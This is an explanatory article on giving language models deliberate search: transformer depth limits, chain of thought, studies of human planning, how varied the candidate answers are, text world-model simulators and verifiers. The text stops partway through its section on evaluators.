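# Adding Deliberate Search to Language Models: Generating, Simulating and Rejecting Alternatives

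## One pass through a language model and a person's deliberation

Deliberate search is a way of deciding by thinking of several options, working out where each would lead, rejecting the poor ones and using the results to choose what to consider next, until an option is good enough. People do this when they play chess or plan a holiday, and game-playing programs have done it for decades. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have no such procedure built in. They produce text one small piece at a time, with a fixed amount of sequential computation before each piece.

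Researchers have tried to add the missing procedure in several ways. Some wrap the model in a search program, some have it criticise its own drafts, some train it to write out long reasoning, and others build networks that run their own layers repeatedly. All of this takes computing time, and a simpler alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and choose among the answers. Judging these methods requires knowing what a model can do in a single step of writing and what people actually do when they deliberate, which is less than the description above suggests.

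### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a new vector for each position as a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it. A second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

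A forward pass runs the input through all the model's layers once and produces probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model with 64 layers uses all 64 for every token, whether it is the word "the" or the last digit of a difficult sum.

A model can also write intermediate text before its answer and read it back as it continues. This written reasoning, called "chain of thought", gives the model more passes to work on a problem before it answers.

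### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Within a pass, a transformer does an enormous amount of work in parallel, but the work it can do in sequence is limited because each layer can build only on the layers below it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind calculated the longest chain of elementary operations between the input and the next token. An operation might be adding or multiplying two numbers, and each needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the chain is at most 4,490 operations long in the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The bigger model therefore has 27 times the parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth. Several thousand operations is less than it sounds, because the count includes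 all the small arithmetic inside a layer, and summing a few thousand numbers already takes a dozen operations in sequence.

The chain of serial steps in one pass has not lengthened much as models have improved. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that in models with public weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

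Complexity theorists have shown that a fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute. They model a computation as a circuit of simple gates and ask how deep the circuit must be. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, whose width grows at most polynomially with the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the results for transformers. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the input length, and writes no intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in TC0. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and stacks the circuits. Since the number of layers does not grow with the input, neither does the depth of the stack.

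One problem close to search is deciding whether any route leads from one point to another on a map of points joined by lines. The natural method follows the lines outward from the starting point, and the number of steps grows with the map. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the TC0 result to argue that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot solve this problem directly.

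Written reasoning loosens the limit by an amount that depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) says that each intermediate token can serve as "a kind of recurrent state". If the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, the transformer stays inside TC0. If it grows polynomially, one idealised version of the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that written steps raise the cap on serial work from the number of layers to the number of steps.

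The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols while moving along a tape. The written tokens record what the machine did at each step. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the network adds up all past movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote. Another way to add depth is to run the same layers several times, as looped networks do. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) supports this approach by showing that a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is enough for the route problem, while widening a network of fixed depth hardly helps.

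The theoretical limit on a single pass is weaker evidence for needing search than people sometimes claim. It depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It also concerns the hardest cases as inputs grow without bound, so a particular model may have enough layers for a given short problem. A related theorem needs no conjecture, but Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that it would start to limit a model with 28 layers only when the prompt's token count had more than 10^34 digits.

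How much a model can search in one forward pass should also depend on the kind of search. A forward pass is good at parallel work such as comparing many options one step ahead, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Looking far ahead, however, should require more depth than a single pass has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a known result that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve planning problems in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within one pass.

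The positive half of the theory shows that some setting of the network's weights could use written steps to carry out any polynomial-time procedure, including search. It does not show that training will find such a setting. A long calculation can also proceed step by step without including any alternatives.

Kurtulush's experiment bears on whether the limit matters at ordinary lengths. Three open models from 2024 answered school word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) with and without room to write out steps. They got between 14% and 40% right when limited to 32 tokens, and between 74% and 94% with written steps. Accuracy without written steps fell as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with them stayed roughly level. On two benchmarks of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, writing added between 0 and 4.6 percentage points. A shortage of sequential work would produce this pattern,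 but the experiment doesn't prove that it did. The multiple-choice questions may have been in the models' training data, and preventing written steps probably also takes the models away from the way they learned to do arithmetic. The result supports written reasoning more than it supports search, because these word problems require steps in the right order and seldom a choice between plans.

### Hofstadter's surprise

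The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *I Am a Strange Loop*, had long regarded loops as central to the mind. In an interview posted in June 2023, he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from "a network that only goes in one direction". He said it made no sense to him and attributed that to his own naivety.

Readers discussing the interview under the post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* replied that generation as a whole is already a loop, because the network runs one way but every token it writes goes back in as input. One of them observed that a model must commit to a token after a fixed number of steps but can keep producing tokens without any fixed limit.

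Readers disagreed about how much information the loop can carry. One called it "relatively low bandwidth" and compared it to jotting down thoughts and rereading them. Another objected that the model has access to nearly all of its earlier text each time and could reconstruct most of what it had worked out before. The architecture partly supports both views. Attention can reach the vectors that earlier positions produced in the layer below, so much of the earlier work remains available. But attention cannot carry what the upper layers have worked out back to the lower ones. In a standard transformer, only the written token does that, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits.

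This answers Hofstadter's puzzle but leaves open whether the model searches. A model can repeat this loop ten thousand times and write a long essay without ever considering an alternative.

### How people search

Psychologists often study deliberation through board games, where the options are easy to count. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, which has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions. They wrote a program that plays by searching, then looked for the settings that best reproduced each person's moves.

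*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) gives a small example of how that program works. Black is to move and is considering two moves. A quick scoring rule, which counts useful patterns of pieces, gives one move 2.3 and the other 1.8. The program follows the higher-scoring move and simulates two replies by White. The more damaging reply leaves Black with only 0.3, so the program lowers the move's score to 0.3 and turns to the other move, which still scores 1.8.

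This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of search. The imagined positions form a tree that branches at every choice. A candidate is an option being considered, and simulation is predicting what would follow from it without playing it. The evaluator is whatever produces the scores. Breadth is the number of candidates at a step, and depth is the number of steps the search looks ahead; both are two here. Backtracking is returning to an earlier point and continuing differently, as the program does when it goes back to Black's second move. The program also prunes by dropping any candidate that scores far below the best one and everything that would follow from it. Pruning saves effort but also discards winning lines that begin badly.

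Fitted to 40 players, the program predicted 41% of the moves it had not seen on a 36-square board, which is respectable given how erratic people are. A neural network that Kuperwajs and colleagues trained on nearly 10 million games from a phone app predicted the exact move only 42% of the time, though it captured patterns that the search program missed. When van Opheusden and colleagues removed the tree search, the scoring rule or the simulated lapses of attention from their program, it predicted people's moves less well.

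The best-fitting depth was 4 to 6 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, for participants in general and not just the experts. Depth rose with practice, both over five laboratory sessions and among 1,000 users of the app. Over the five sessions, players gained about 90 points on a chess-style rating. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They warn against reading the depth too literally, because the program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones more loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice has settled.

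Estimates for chess are similar, with one large exception. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies estimating that top players look an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead, and another study that gives a figure of 13.8 for grandmasters.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied how people reason about unfamiliar games. They built 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the participants, and ran a series of studies with more than 1,000 people. In one study, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated who would win. The model that best matched their estimates simulates about five to seven games between simple players. These players look only one step ahead and choose moves based on whether they help their own side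 or block the opponent. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates, practically all that any model could have explained given the noise in the answers. An "expert" version that looked about five moves ahead with a richer scoring rule accounted for 65%, and a version with random play accounted for 47%.

The same simple player also matched how 302 people actually played, fitting their moves best of three models in 37 of 41 games. Late in a game, with fewer squares left, deeper models fitted about as well. The "expert" differs from the simple player in both depth and scoring, so Collins and colleagues' separate test of depth is important: looking further ahead still made the fit to people's estimates worse. All the games were variants of tic-tac-toe, so people may not look just one step ahead elsewhere.

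These studies infer search from the moves it produces. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, observed it more directly. They gave 915 people a k-in-a-row position with a forced win, and a practice board on which to try moves for both sides before answering. A standard search algorithm has to examine between 49 and 97,098 positions to solve the puzzle, depending on the board. Participants tried between 21 and 40 moves whichever board they had. Their success rate was lower on harder boards, but only by a factor of two or three. They pruned severely, scoring squares by the lines that ran through them and then mainly following the lines that their own last move had opened. This habit tended to make them miss moves with which the opponent could win. The participants were paid online workers, who had some reason to hurry, and they spent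 no more time on harder boards.

People can plan further ahead when a problem plainly demands it. Eluchans and colleagues had people trace a path through a grid to collect all the gems on it, in puzzles that required planning one to eight gems ahead. They analysed 65 participants, whose first attempts usually matched those of a planner with the smallest planning depth that could solve the puzzle.

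Theory offers some support for these ways of saving effort. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) gives the example of a traveller with limited time, who can glance at many countries or think one or two trips through to the choice of restaurant. Its analysis generally favours considering few options at each level and planning many levels ahead. Broad sampling is better only when good outcomes are rare and the capacity to search is small, and then only slightly. This is more consistent with Collins's novices than it first appears, because an imagined game can run to its end even though each move in it gets only one step of thought. But the traveller in the model has to allocate all the thinking before seeing any results, while a real person can change course partway through deliberating.

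Rationality bloggers also informally call this loop "babble and prune". A loose filter lets through many half-formed thoughts, then a strict one rejects most of them. The phrase is useful because it separates two steps that can fail independently. Someone who generates poor ideas and filters them strictly ends up with nothing to say. This problem is harder to see in board games, where the rules determine the legal moves. Someone choosing a career or a proof strategy has to come up with the options first, and the experiments provide much less evidence about that step.

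### A checklist for deliberate search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. A fixed series of steps, however long, does not qualify. Together with the human studies, this gives five things to look for in any system whose builders describe it as searching.

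1. It produces several distinct candidates. Ten rewordings of one plan count as one candidate.
2. It simulates consequences, working out what would follow from a candidate before committing to it. One step may be enough, as it seems to be for novices at a new game.
3. It evaluates the candidates in the light of those consequences. The evaluator can be the same model, another model or a program that checks by rule.
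4. It rejects candidates, and the rejection changes what it tries next. The score of 0.3 sent the four-in-a-row program back to Black's other move. A system that would have written the same five answers whatever their scores is choosing among samples, which is a different and simpler thing.
5. It has a rule for stopping that responds to what it has found. Nwadike and colleagues would fail a system that always takes exactly three or five steps, because a hard problem may need more. People do not always pass this one themselves: Amir's participants gave up after a few dozen moves on easy and hard boards alike.

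## Generating alternatives and simulating their consequences

In most existing systems, a language model both generates the candidates and predicts their consequences. Its candidates tend to resemble one another, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

### Ways to ask for candidates

The simplest way to get several candidates is to send the model the same prompt several times. A program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers usually differ. A setting called the temperature controls how much they differ. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only other option 20%. At a temperature of 1 those figures stay the same, at 2 they become 67% and 33%, and at 0.5 they become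 94% and 6%. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even at every step, including where only one token makes sense, so very high settings produce nonsense.

A single prompt can also ask for a list of alternatives. The model then writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, which helps it avoid repeating itself. Or a program can keep the earlier answers in the conversation and ask each time for something different. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* introduces a stricter version for programming problems, "denial prompting", in which each new prompt adds a constraint that rules out part of the previous solution. If the first solution used a loop, the next prompt might forbid loops.

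In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or every answer the model could think of. They collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests. With a model picked at random from 18 open ones, the single-answer prompt gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, the two-answer prompt 18.3 and the all-answers prompt 27.8. However, average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. On a second set of questions, answers from the all-answers prompt were about a third as long as those from the single-answer prompt.

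The full list still scored higher on the researchers' combined measure, at 18.1% against 9.9% for single answers. This measure adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total, so it suits someone who wants a range of usable ideas. A search that ends in one choice benefits more from a single excellent candidate, and these averages don't show whether the lists contained one.

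Independent draws suit candidates that each need a lot of work, such as programs or proofs, because every draw gets a full response and all of them can run at once. Lists suit short options, such as research questions or possible next steps in a plan. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Verbalized Sampling* that quality drops when a prompt asks for too many items, so they requested five at a time and repeated the request. Asking for something different is most useful when the reason a candidate failed is known and can be included in the prompt. This method is slower, because each request has to wait for the previous answer.

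### Near-duplicate candidates

Ten answers sampled from a model may contain only two distinct ideas. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) counts how many of a model's answers are functionally different, meaning that a user who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as a second story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier matched the human labels on 79% of the held-out pairs, so the counts are approximate.

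When sampled ten times per prompt at a temperature of 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct answers and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Smaller models gave more distinct answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.74, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion averaged 3.20. But much of the small model's variety was of little use, and it scored lower than the large one on a measure that combined novelty with quality. The researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, with eight answers to each. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution.

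Newer models have the same problem. Liu and colleagues ran their full-list prompt on several 2026 models and again collected 50 answers per request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.7 and GPT-5.4 27.0. About half of these models' answers repeated one already on the list.

Another common measure uses embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and gives two texts with nearly the same meaning a similarity close to 1. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity within a set of 50 exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Raising the temperature to 2, while filtering out the least plausible tokens, still left 61% of pairs above 0.8. Responses from different companies' models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so a search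 that draws on several models may gain less variety than its designer expects.

The 0.8 threshold makes the problem look worse than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and often a style, all of which raise their embedding similarity. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* crossed the threshold two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the threshold alone suggests.

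Schaeffer and colleagues' own data still show strong repetition. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor instead of listing several, 85% used a river. Other metaphors, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, also appeared. At the 85% rate, a search drawing single-metaphor responses from the pooled models would need about seven draws, on average, to get its first metaphor without a river.

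So models can produce varied alternatives, but it is hard to get them to do so. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches the same view from about 1.1 million poems by 16 open models, which could write varied poems but mostly did not. They came closest to human variety when the prompt was rare or unusual. Near-duplicates waste a search's budget because, as *PRISM* (2026) puts it, "repeated samples revisit the same trajectories". A program may record ten alternatives when only two are meaningfully different.

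### Why training narrows the choice

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection. They then usually train it on example answers, and after that on preferences. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

*Verbalized Sampling* traces the repetition to raters' preferences. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical text even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct, they tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a base model gave a higher probability.

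The consequences follow from a short derivation. Let the reward for an answer be its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. The data gave α values of 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Preference training maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best solution makes the probability of each answer proportional to

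(base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. γ is greater than 1 whenever raters favor typical answers even slightly. If γ is 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. This is the same as applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole answers.

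Preferences are only part of the cause, though. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The line of models that writes out long reasoning lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning when it learned from example answers, which came from just two other models. Preference training then removed only another 4 points. A second line, with examples from more sources, lost 38% at the first stage and another 23 points in preference training. A third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

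By the end of the first two lines, 16 answers were about as varied as 1.8 completely different ones, down from 3.4 for the base model. Their wording often became more varied at the same time. On story prompts, the long-reasoning model's scores rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for variety of words but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for variety of meaning. A reader skimming these answers could easily mistake them for different plans.

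Some of the loss in variety was harmless, because a base model makes many different mistakes and training removes them. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on a set of Python problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. They also measured only final answers, so two routes to the same solution could have counted as one.

### Asking for probabilities

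*Verbalized Sampling* remedies this by changing the prompt, for example from "Tell me a joke about coffee" to a request for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. The most typical reply to the first prompt is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to the second should be a spread of jokes closer to the distribution the base model learned. This fits with earlier work that *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews, in which models often described a probability distribution accurately but failed to sample from it.

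The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For each writing prompt they collected 30 answers, five per call when the method allowed it. Their diversity score is 100% minus the average embedding similarity, so a higher score means more varied answers.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per conversation | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
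| "Another one" in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The method's headline gain in diversity, 1.6 to 2.1 times, is measured against asking for one answer at a time. Compared with asking for a plain list of five, the gain is 6% to 20%, so most of the benefit on these embedding scores comes from asking for several answers at once. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave jokes from single requests 1.83, those from lists 2.93 and those from lists with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

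The probabilities let a prompt control how varied the answers are, which a plain list does not. For example, a prompt can ask for answers with a probability below 1%. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more varied answers. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the smaller models lost more quality.

The researchers report that their prompts recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that changes made only at the time of use cannot repair the narrowing. In their main experiment on this point, they switched off the model's written reasoning. This did not help, but it is weak evidence that prompting the model differently would also fail.

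One experiment gives indirect evidence that variety is useful. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions under each kind of prompt, a second model solved them, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the results. Without this training, the small model scored 27.2% on three mathematics benchmarks. Training on questions written one at a time lowered its score slightly to 26.1%, while questions from lists raised it to 30.5% and questions from lists with probabilities raised it to 32.7%. Varied questions were better training data, but the experiment doesn't show whether varied candidates help a search find a better answer. That depends on how well the evaluator can recognise one.

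### Using a model as its own simulator

After generating candidate actions, a search needs to predict the result of each. In chess, the rules determine the next position, but a website or a conversation has no such rules for the search to consult, so researchers use a language model to predict what will happen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define this kind of predictor, called a text world model, as a function that takes the current state and a possible action and returns a text description of the next state.

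A puzzle with toy blocks shows the procedure. The state might be the text "The blue block is on the red block. The red and green blocks are on the table." The goal is to put the red block on the green one. The program prompts the model for possible actions, and the model suggests, among others, moving the blue block to the table. When prompted for the result of that move, the model writes that all three blocks are on the table, and this text becomes the new state. The model then proposes putting the red block on the green one and predicts a state that meets the goal, all without moving a real block. If the first suggestion had been to move the blue block onto the green one, the predicted state would have shown the green block covered, and the program could have gone back to try another action.

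Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built this loop in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* and called it Reasoning via Planning. One model both proposed actions and predicted the resulting states, while a search algorithm decided which branch to extend. On planning problems, a Llama model with 33 billion parameters did a third better with this method than GPT-4 did with ordinary written reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from simulation and how much from the search and scoring around it. Both models are long out of date, but later systems have kept the basic design.

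The state has to contain everything that will matter later, which is difficult. In a text game set in a house, the description may not mention what is inside a closed drawer, so a model has to guess what opening it would reveal. Web pages have the opposite problem of too much text. A page can run to thousands of tokens while a click changes only a few items, so some systems predict only the change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that this works about as well as predicting the whole page for short plans but deteriorates fastest as plans get longer. One likely reason is that the model then has to reconstruct the page from many predicted changes.

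In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied simulation to browsing with a system called WebDreamer. Before the system acts, a language model describes what each candidate action would probably do. WebDreamer then carries out the most promising action and repeats the process from the resulting page. On three benchmarks, it did substantially better than agents that only react to the current page. It was also competitive with a tree search that tries actions on the site itself, and was 4 to 5 times as efficient. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million synthesised examples of web interactions, and it simulated the effects of actions about as well as GPT-4o.

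Board games permit a stricter test because the rules determine the next position. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a language model on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position as text, the model estimates the value of the possible moves and writes out the position that follows. A search program using the model could look ahead without a game engine to supply the positions, and reached grandmaster level at chess. The model learned from a large amount of game data, so the result shows how precise a trained simulator can become but is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

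Reasoning models may not simulate much on their own. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict the outcomes of the same 121 new board games for which people seemed to imagine a few quick matches. DeepSeek R1, whose written reasoning can be read, played out moves in only some of the games. More often, it drew analogies with familiar games or tried to calculate the answer. GPT-5's predictions were much closer to the results of optimal play, accounting for 82% of the variation compared with R1's 43%, and they resembled the predictions of programs that search. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's full reasoning, so it is unclear how the model made these predictions.

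### How accurate the predictions are

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's prediction of the next state exactly matched the real one in five text environments: household tasks, science experiments, an adventure game, an online shop and a collection of software tools. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for two general models that saw three examples in the prompt, and for a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment.

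| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| Adventure game (TextWorld) | 49.1 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 56.7 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The trained model is far ahead, but its lead in understanding is smaller than the table suggests, because an exact match requires the right wording as well as the right facts. GPT-5 scored 13% on the science tasks without examples and 49% with three. The examples more likely helped it match the expected format than understand the physics. The general models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since been released.

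The amount of data needed before accuracy levels off depends on the environment. In the household, science and adventure settings, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded interactions. In the shop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and with the software tools it had not levelled off at 160,000. A shop's search results are harder to predict than the opening of a door, because they depend on a catalogue that the model has never seen.

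### How errors add up

If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of getting twenty right. To get ten steps right nine times out of ten, it needs about 99% accuracy per step. On the household tasks, about 7% of ten-step predictions would be free of error at Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77% accuracy, and about 99% at the trained model's 99.9%.

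Real errors are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of getting every step right. A model that never errs in half of all situations and is right 90% of the time per step in the other half has an average accuracy of 95%. It gets ten steps right 67% of the time, compared with 60% if its errors were independent, because its mistakes cluster in the hard cases. If later steps are harder to predict than earlier ones, the chance falls instead. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language-model simulations become substantially less accurate as they get longer.

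An error in the simulator also matters only if it affects the plan. *From Word to World* tested this by having agents complete whole tasks inside the trained simulator and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. The replays succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment on household tasks, 91% as often on science tasks and 92% as often in the adventure game. Yet the simulator was only 70.6% accurate per step in the adventure game, and multiplying that over ten steps would leave about 3% of runs free of errors. Most of the mismatches must have been differences in wording or in details that didn't affect the task.

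In the online shop, the ratio was only 67%. Much of the shortfall came from search results, which the simulator had to make up. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio with GPT-4o as the agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent using deliberate search can often do the same by looking up what it cannot predict and simulating the rest.

Searching introduces another bias. A program that simulates twenty plans and picks the best-looking one will favour plans whose results it predicted too optimistically, so its prediction for the chosen plan is likely to be less accurate than its average prediction. WebDreamer limits this problem by planning again from the real page after it acts, so errors accumulate only over the few steps it looks ahead.

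### Imagining an outcome or trying it

Predicting consequences is often unnecessary. Running a program shows what it does, usually within seconds, so a language model's guess about the output is useful only when the run would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A coding agent can test changes on a copy of the files and then discard the copy. Where the real system is unavailable but its rules are clear, a language model can write an ordinary program that simulates it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* also covers this approach. The simulator applies its rules consistently however long it runs, including any the model misunderstood.

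A search that tries alternatives by clicking through a website has to return to earlier pages, which Gu and colleagues note is often impractical on real sites. For example, the back button does not cancel an order or recall a message. Each trial also takes time, and some trials change the site for later ones.

*From Word to World* tests the use of simulation before an action that the agent cannot undo. In the online shop, checking out ends the task, even if the agent has chosen the wrong product. The agent simulated the checkout first, went through with it only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. Stronger agents gained less. GPT-5 rose from 51.0% to 53.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61.0% to 62.0%, or to 65.0% with up to four checks.

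More checking helped some agents but not others. GPT-4o rose from 32.4% with two checks to 36.7% with up to 50, but with up to 50 GPT-5 returned to 51.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 62.0%. The researchers attribute this to repeated checks changing the course of the interaction and leading the agent into situations where the simulator is less reliable. An agent that keeps checking until an action passes will also eventually have one pass by mistake.

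If the simulator wrongly predicts failure, the agent loses a little time browsing, but if it wrongly predicts success, the agent buys the wrong thing. Even with the best number of checks, the strongest agent failed on 35% of its tasks. That failure rate is tolerable in a simulated shop, but before deleting a database, it would be safer to try the command on a copy.

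## Judging alternatives and rejecting bad ones

A search can generate varied candidates and simulate each one well, but still end with a poor choice if it evaluates them badly. The evaluator can be the same model, another model or a rule-based program. These differ in how much compute they use, the range of problems they cover and, above all, how often they are wrong.

### The choice of evaluator

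The easiest evaluator to set up is the model that wrote the candidates. A program can prompt it to score each candidate, pick the better of two, or criticize a candidate and then revise it. Criticism is more useful than a score because it can point to the faulty step, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

A trained verifier is a model that has learned to predict whether a solution is correct. To train one that judges whole solutions, developers collect many solutions to problems with known answers and label each one by whether its final answer is correct. These labels are easy to produce, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the verifier can score a solution only once it is finished. A step-level verifier scores every step, so a search can drop a bad solution partway through. Training it requires labels for individual steps, which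 take more work to produce.

The program also has to combine the step scores into one. If nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.3, their average is 0.91, which looks excellent. But one false step invalidates a proof, so the lowest score is a better guide for proofs.

A verifier's scores don't always improve on a simple vote. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), single answers were right 42.1% of the time on average over five sets of questions, and the most common of 25 answers was right 55.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by an imperfect verifier's scores gave 55.0%. The weighting raised accuracy from 38.5% to 40.0% on olympiad problems but lowered it from 47.8% to 43.6% on commonsense questions.

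An exact checker tests correctness by rule. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and a proof checker confirms that every line follows from the permitted rules. The result is reliable only for what the rule covers. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof can establish a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Most decisions, such as which job to take, have no exact checker.

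### Why judging can be easier than solving

The main argument for having a model check its own answers for mistakes is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, for example, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a whole formula is true. For the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C), anyone can confirm that A true, B false and C true is a solution by checking the three brackets in turn. Finding a solution can be much harder, because every extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and 100 variables have about 10^30.

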